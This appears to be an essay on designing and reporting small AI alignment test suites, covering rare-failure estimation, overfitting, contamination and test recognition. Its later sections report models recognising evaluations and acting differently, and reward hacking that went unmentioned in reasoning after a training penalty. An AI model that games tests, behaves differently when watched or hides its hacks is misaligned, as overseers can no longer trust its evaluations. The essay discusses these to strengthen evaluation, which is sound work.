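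Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, mix a model with a less safe variant, measure failures where they are common and extrapolate back to the original. They tested this on one small model, Qwen 3 4B. The latest version of the idea, from Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, needs only one batch of labelled answers. ALE compares a model before and after safety training, then reverses the change in its word probabilities and continues past the starting point until failures are frequent. The probabilities of the words in the failed answers reveal how quickly the failure rate is changing, so ALE can extend a line back to the safe model:

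log P(target) = log P(measured) + (target − measured) × slope

In one example, the safe model is at position −1, the original is at 0, and the measurement was taken at 4.5, where 124 of 1,024 answers failed. A slope of 1.5 would put the safe model's failure rate at about 3 in 100,000, and a slope of 1.7 at 1 in 100,000, so small errors in the slope change the estimate a lot. Even so, 37 of ALE's 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct counts. The largest misses were about eight times too low and five times too high.

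All the failures in that experiment were insecure code that one model, Qwen3-8B, wrote in response to fixed prompts. Nobody has shown that ALE works as well for a long office task in which an agent might hide a mistake. ALE also requires word probabilities from both versions of the model and a failure that the safety training made rarer.

An estimate for one prompt may not apply to a rewording of it. Angell and colleagues found that when another model paraphrased a request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19%. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), whose method doesn't need access to the model's internals, also reports that its estimates varied substantially with the range of prompts. These methods are best for following up on a specific failure the tester already has reason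 to worry about.

### What to report

A pass means little to readers who don't know how the tester chose the questions or when she stopped. A report on a small suite should state:

- the exact system tested, including its version, instructions, tools and sampling settings
- the situations the verdict is meant to cover, and whether the tester drew the questions from them at random or picked them by hand
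- the number of different situations, the number of repeats of each, and how she combined the repeats
- the pass mark and stopping rule, whether she fixed them in advance, and any earlier attempts
- the failure rates or candidate value functions for which she calculated false passes and false fails
- the number of failures, an upper limit on the failure rate if the sample was random, and a description of any serious failure
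- who or what judged the answers, the judge's known error rates, and how many answers people checked
- any unfinished, filtered or unscored trials

For the hotel assistant, the main result might read: "We drew 89 booking requests at random from last month's 12,000 and gave each to the assistant once. Two people read every answer. We had decided in advance to allow up to four failures, and we found two. The failure rate on such requests is below 7% at 95% confidence. We did not test refunds." If the tester used three hand-picked questions instead, she should leave out the percentage and say which value functions those questions can distinguish.

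## Keeping a small suite from being overfit

A system's score on a small suite can overstate how well it behaves elsewhere, even if nobody cheats. A tester may overfit the questions to the systems she used to choose them, or a company may try many versions of its assistant and release the one with the best score. The questions may also end up in training data, or the assistant may recognise the test and behave differently during it. Each of these problems is worse for a suite of 25 questions than for one of 400.

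### Questions fitted to the systems that selected them

A tester who picks the 20 most informative questions from 5,000 drafts picks some that only look informative by chance. Suppose she has six reference systems, three instructed to serve the guest and three instructed to earn commission. She keeps a draft if the first three pass it and the other three fail it. Even if every draft were worthless and each system passed or failed it at random with equal probability, about 78 of the 5,000 drafts (one in 64) would separate the two groups perfectly.

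The mistake shows up when the questions separate good from bad much less well on new systems, as happened with Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' most discriminating items. A short suite is more vulnerable because it keeps only the draft questions with the most extreme results, and luck contributes most to those results. The 78 flukes could make up at most 8% of a 1,000-question suite but could fill a 20-question one.

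The tester can fix this fairly easily by running the 78 questions on six new reference systems. Only about one question should separate the groups again by chance. The new systems need to be different models, since the same model with the same instructions would probably repeat its quirks.

### Choosing the version that scores best

Suppose a company has 100 versions of its assistant, each of which behaves well in 80% of situations, and tests them all on 25 questions drawn at random. The chance that a particular version passes at least 24 is

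25 × 0.8²⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8²⁵ = 2.7%

If the versions' results are independent, the chance that at least one of the hundred scores 96% or higher is 1 − (1 − 0.0274)¹⁰⁰, or about 94%. The chance that at least one gets a perfect score is 32%. The company could then advertise a 96% score for an assistant that fails one guest in five, even though nobody trained it on the questions.

On 400 questions, the best of the hundred would typically score about 85%. The standard error of each score falls from 8 percentage points to 2, so luck raises the top score less. With either suite size, the winner's advantage disappears on new questions. Its expected score on another 25 is 80%, and its chance of passing 24 or more is back to 2.7%. A company that picks a version by its score should therefore test that version on new questions before quoting a result.

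Real versions of an assistant are often near-copies that fail the same questions, so the best of a hundred versions is less likely to score well by luck than the best of a hundred independent models. But a company can also use each score to decide what to change next, which is more damaging. If each of the 25 questions has two possible answers, a company that sees only the total score can submit any set of answers, then switch one answer at a time and check whether the total rises or falls. It will know every correct answer after 26 scores, or after 401 for a 400-question suite, and can then build an assistant that passes the whole suite but treats real guests no better than before.

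### Limiting what each score reveals

Statisticians call data analysis adaptive when the analyst chooses each step based on earlier results. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) began a line of research on keeping results valid in this setting. If an algorithm controls which results the analyst sees, the amount of data needed can grow with the square root of the number of results she requests. Getting 100 results then takes about ten times as much data as getting one, ignoring constants. For arbitrary requests, no computationally efficient method can do much better.

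The reusable holdout, from *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), is one such algorithm. The analyst can use a training set freely, but she can access a second, held-out set only through the algorithm. When she asks for a result, the algorithm computes it on both sets and compares the two. If they roughly agree, it returns the training result, which reveals very little about the held-out set. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out result with random noise added.

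Suppose a company has a public practice set and the tester has a private one. If an assistant scores 92% on the practice set and 91% on the private set, the tester reports 92%. If the private score is 75% instead, the tester might report 77%, which warns the company but is too imprecise to reveal individual answers. An experiment on synthetic data showed how reusing an ordinary holdout misleads an analyst and how the algorithm prevents it. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) offers a method for a broader range of hypotheses and suggests using it to confirm findings just before publication.

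*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) addresses machine-learning competition leaderboards, where teams submit entries repeatedly. Organisers had tried rounding scores and limiting how often teams could submit, but had little theory for judging whether this was enough. The Ladder algorithm shows a team a new score only if it beats the team's best score so far by more than a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. With a margin of two questions, a company that switches one answer at a time learns nothing from the score, because each switch changes the total by at most one.

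Blum and Hardt proved that the Ladder algorithm keeps a leaderboard accurate even when teams base their entries on earlier scores, and it also worked well on real entries from a Kaggle competition. But the guarantee needs a lot of data. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) concludes that something like the Ladder is inevitable, and that the number of examples needed to keep the error within ε grows like M/ε³, where M is the number of accounts a participant holds. For one account and an error of ten percentage points, that is about 1,000 questions, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

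A 25-question suite can't offer that guarantee, and a suitable margin is hard to choose. The standard error of a score near 80% is two questions, so a smaller margin would often let lucky gains count as progress, and a larger one would hide real progress. The tester can still apply the principle by reporting only a pass or a fail and limiting the number of attempts. If the pass mark is 24, a company that starts with 13 correct answers and changes one answer at a time would see only fails.

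### How much reuse has harmed real benchmarks

The best-known evidence on overfitting comes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers used for years to compare image classifiers. In 2019, Recht and colleagues recreated it with new images, following the original collection method. Well-known models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images, but their ranking stayed the same (reviewed in Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026, *The Benchmarking Epistemology*).

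Recht and colleagues suspected that the drop came from subtle differences in how they had collected the new images, rather than from reuse. The gap was smaller for newer, more accurate models, which reuse wouldn't explain, because their designers had had longer to adapt to the old images. Researchers who later built other alternatives to ImageNet also found that absolute scores dropped a lot while rankings stayed stable. Years of reuse thus seem to have harmed ImageNet much less than the theory allows.

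This is less reassuring for a small alignment suite. ImageNet's evaluation set has roughly 100 images for each of 1,000 classes, so the standard error of an 80% score is about 0.13 percentage points. Picking the best of 100 equally good models would raise the reported score by about 0.3 points, compared with 16 points on the 25-question suite. Also, a pass-or-fail verdict depends on the absolute score, and only the ranking held up on ImageNet. Even carefully written equivalent questions may turn out harder, so a lower score on a new suite doesn't prove that anyone overfitted the old one.

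### Test questions in the training data

Public test questions can enter training data through copies on websites, or because the people who build the training set and the test use the same sources. *PsychoSafe* (2026), which trained a model to refuse harmful requests in a psychologically informed way, found that its training data contained 37 of the 440 basic prompts in the safety benchmark SORRY-Bench, both of which drew on public safety datasets. A company may also train on public questions deliberately, and *aiXamine* (2025) warns that tailoring systems to public safety datasets can inflate their scores.

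Training on test items can raise scores substantially. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 53.3% after training on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six entire mathematics and science benchmarks, compared with 42.5% after training on 15,000 clean examples. The contaminated version gained nothing on one mathematics benchmark, but on another it scored 44.5%, above the 37.5% scored by a version trained on 1.2 million clean examples. These benchmarks test skill, so the size of the gain may differ on tests of values.

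A small suite is easier to learn, and its leaks are harder to spot. Three copies of a 25-question suite add up to 75 examples, compared with about 3,700 for three copies of those six benchmarks. The damage is also less predictable. If 8% of a pool has leaked, as with SORRY-Bench, a suite of 20 questions drawn from it has about a 23% chance of containing three or more leaked questions, or at least 15% of the test.

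Training on one kind of request can also make a system worse at handling others. *PsychoSafe* tested its model on 200 unsafe requests from XSTest, which pairs them with similarly worded safe requests. The trained model refused only 17% of the unsafe ones, down from 59% before training. It had learned to refuse requests like those in its training data, and probably treated the XSTest requests as a different kind. A tester who used only questions close to the training data would have missed the drop.

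The usual sign of contamination is a lower score on new questions than on old ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten guardrail models, which screen requests for harmful content, on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate overall, scored 91.0% on the public prompts and 33.8% on the new ones. The smallest drop was 6.5 percentage points.

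Part of this gap comes from the share of harmless prompts in each set rather than from contamination. About 38% of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones, so a guardrail that let everything through would also score about 32 points lower on the new set. This difference can't explain the whole drop for Qwen3Guard-8B, whose scores imply that it caught at least 85% of the harmful public prompts and at most 36% of the harmful new ones. But many of the new prompts presented harmful requests as business or research tasks, which may be harder to recognise. Young treats contamination as a possible explanation, and the experiment can't separate it from difficulty.

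A developer can check whether test questions have leaked into the training data. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) compared publicly available safety questions with its training data by meaning, to catch reworded copies as well as exact ones, then removed the overlapping questions and tested on the remaining 1,900. An outside tester can't do this without access to the training data. Removing the questions may not be enough. In a 2026 study by Deckenbach and colleagues, discussed in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026), models scored as safer on safety benchmarks after training on synthetic documents that described how evaluations are designed.

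### Systems that recognise the test

A system that recognises a test may behave better than usual because it expects someone to check its answers, or worse because it concludes that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. Either way, the test doesn't measure how the system treats real users.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 language models could tell tests from real use. It used 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real conversations and coding sessions. Each model read the transcripts and answered up to five questions about where each one came from, selected to bring out that model's ability. The probability that a model rated a random test as more test-like than a random real transcript ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.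 Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, but it is several releases old, so current models may well do better.

These figures measure how well models can recognise a test when asked. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on how often a model would notice a test unprompted, provided it answers honestly. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, saying so and acting on it.

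Heidari and colleagues found a large gap between internal and stated recognition of tests. In six open models, a simple measure of internal activity distinguished tests from ordinary conversations at some layer. Yet when the models answered 1,000 questions from an honesty test three times each, a judge model found no sign of stated recognition in at least 93.9% of each model's answers. That low rate of recognition depends on the scoring. The judge was told to choose the lower of two categories when unsure. When it scored from 0 to 100 instead, it gave a score above zero to between 57% and 67% of the answers from the fine-tuned Olmo 3 models.

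So a system that doesn't mention the test may still have noticed it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also reports very few explicit mentions, but describes it as likely that models are sometimes aware of a test without saying so.

The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. Heidari and colleagues cite one study in which saying they were being tested had little effect on how open reasoning models behaved, and another in which it made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often. In a third, models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned about being evaluated. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls this recognition the blind spot of any behavioural test. In one case, an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned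 being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

The best sign of the problem is that the system behaves differently on questions it recognises as tests than on similar ones it doesn't, or differently on the suite than in monitored real use. A small suite may contain too few unrecognised questions to show this. Suppose an assistant recognises 80% of the questions as tests and always behaves well on those, but behaves well only 85% of the time on the rest. Its expected score is 97%. With 25 questions, five go unrecognised, and the assistant has a 44% chance of passing all five. With 400, about 80 go unrecognised, and it should fail about 12.

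Testers can check whether a result arises because the model recognises the test. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) used a judge to flag answers where any of 15 models treated the task as an evaluation in its reasoning. For 11 of the models, the judge flagged fewer than 5% of answers in every condition. The effect under study remained after the flagged answers were excluded, and it became slightly larger for some models. This check can't catch a model that recognises the test without saying so in its reasoning.

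### When training hides the evidence

Penalising a model for what it writes can remove evidence that testers rely on. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small, non-production training run in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Reward hacking means taking shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly.

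*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures showing that, over the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline.

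If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of silent ones rose from about 11 to about 46. A tester who counted suspicious words would have concluded that the model had improved considerably. Inspecting its solutions would have given her a better answer.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give this as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The same problem would affect a values suite that looks for bad intentions in the reasoning, or a check for whether the model says it recognises the test. If training penalises the words a check looks for, the check may stop working while the behaviour continues. The example comes from one small run, so its figures don't indicate how large the effect would be in other models.

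### Defences and what they cost

No single defence covers every kind of overfitting, and most of them make results harder to compare or harder for outsiders to examine.

| Defence | Mainly protects against | Cost in comparability | Cost in public scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private questions | Training on the suite | Little while the set stays the same | Outsiders can't check the questions |
| Rotation and exposure limits | Leaks and repeated scoring | Systems answer different questions | Questions stay private until they retire |
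| Newly written questions | Training on old questions | Difficulty may change | Little, if the tester publishes them after use |
| Paraphrase checks | Memorised wording | Little | None |
| A held-out suite built by another method | Questions or training fitted to the main suite | The two suites may measure different things | This suite also has to stay private |
| A ban on training against the suite | Training and selection by score | Scores are comparable only if every company complies | Outsiders depend on company records |

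The most obvious defence is to keep the questions private, but the public then has to trust the tester, because outsiders can't find an ambiguous question or notice that all five questions about privacy concern the same payroll file. The tester can reduce this problem by letting independent reviewers read the suite and by publishing questions once she has retired them. The people who run the test also have to keep the questions from leaking. If the tester reaches the system through the developer's own service, every question passes through the developer's computers, so she needs an agreement that the company won't store the questions or train on them.

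With rotation, the tester draws each suite from a larger bank and retires a question after a set number of uses. A bank of 200 questions with a limit of five uses each allows 50 tests of 20 questions. Adaptive tests need such limits more than fixed ones because they tend to pick the same highly discriminating questions repeatedly. But two systems that answer different questions are harder to compare. If both would pass 80% of situations, the difference between their scores on separate 25-question suites has a standard error of about 11 points. Including a few common questions in every suite helps put the scores on one scale, but those questions get the most exposure.

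New questions, whether people write them or a program does, as in GETA, can't have been in the training data of an existing system, but they may be harder than the old ones. Suppose a new assistant passes 24 of 25 old questions but only 20 of 25 new ones, a drop of 16 points. To estimate how much of the drop comes from difficulty, the tester can give both sets to an older assistant whose training ended before anyone wrote either set. If the older assistant passes 21 old questions and 19 new ones, a drop of 8 points, then difficulty accounts for about half of the new assistant's drop. The other 8 points might come from overfitting, but with so few questions their standard error is about 14 points if the results are independent. With a small suite, this comparison can therefore detect only severe overfitting.

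Paraphrase checks take less work. The tester rewords each question without changing the situation and looks for questions that the system passes only in the original wording. If there are five of these and none that it passes only in the new wording, the chance of such a result is one in 32, assuming that rewording is equally likely to help or hurt. A system trained on reworded copies will pass this check, so the tester should also change some facts to make a different answer right. In the noisy-room request, for instance, the guest could say that she doesn't mind noise and wants the cheapest room, which is now the noisy one. An assistant that has memorised the original answer will still book the quiet room.

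A second suite built by another method gives a more independent check. If the tester found her main questions by searching for disagreement, she can draw the second set from real requests and have different people judge the answers. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) applied this idea to the judge, using Qwen 3 32B to grade models trained on GPT-5 mini's ratings and vice versa, so a model couldn't do well just by learning one judge's quirks. A company should keep the second suite out of development and use it only to decide whether to release the chosen version, because repeated use will lead it to overfit that suite too.

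Real requests may also make a test harder to recognise. Williams and colleagues proposed in 2025 to take real conversations, remove the last response and have the model under test write a new one. This raises privacy questions, and Li and colleagues found that how test-like these conversations seemed to models still depended on which model had written the original responses. They recommend reporting how recognisable a benchmark is alongside its results. For a small suite, that means asking the system how test-like the questions seemed, in a separate session after the test so that asking doesn't alert it beforehand.

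A ban on training against the suite should cover training on the questions or close copies of them, using scores to choose between versions, and penalizing any text that the tester uses as evidence. The company can still train its assistant to put guests before commission in other situations, since the test is meant to encourage that. If the suite exposes a fault, the company can correct it with different examples and then have the assistant tested on new questions. A company can break such a rule by accident, as the Gemini run shows, so a record of the training data, the penalties used and every version tested is stronger evidence than a promise.
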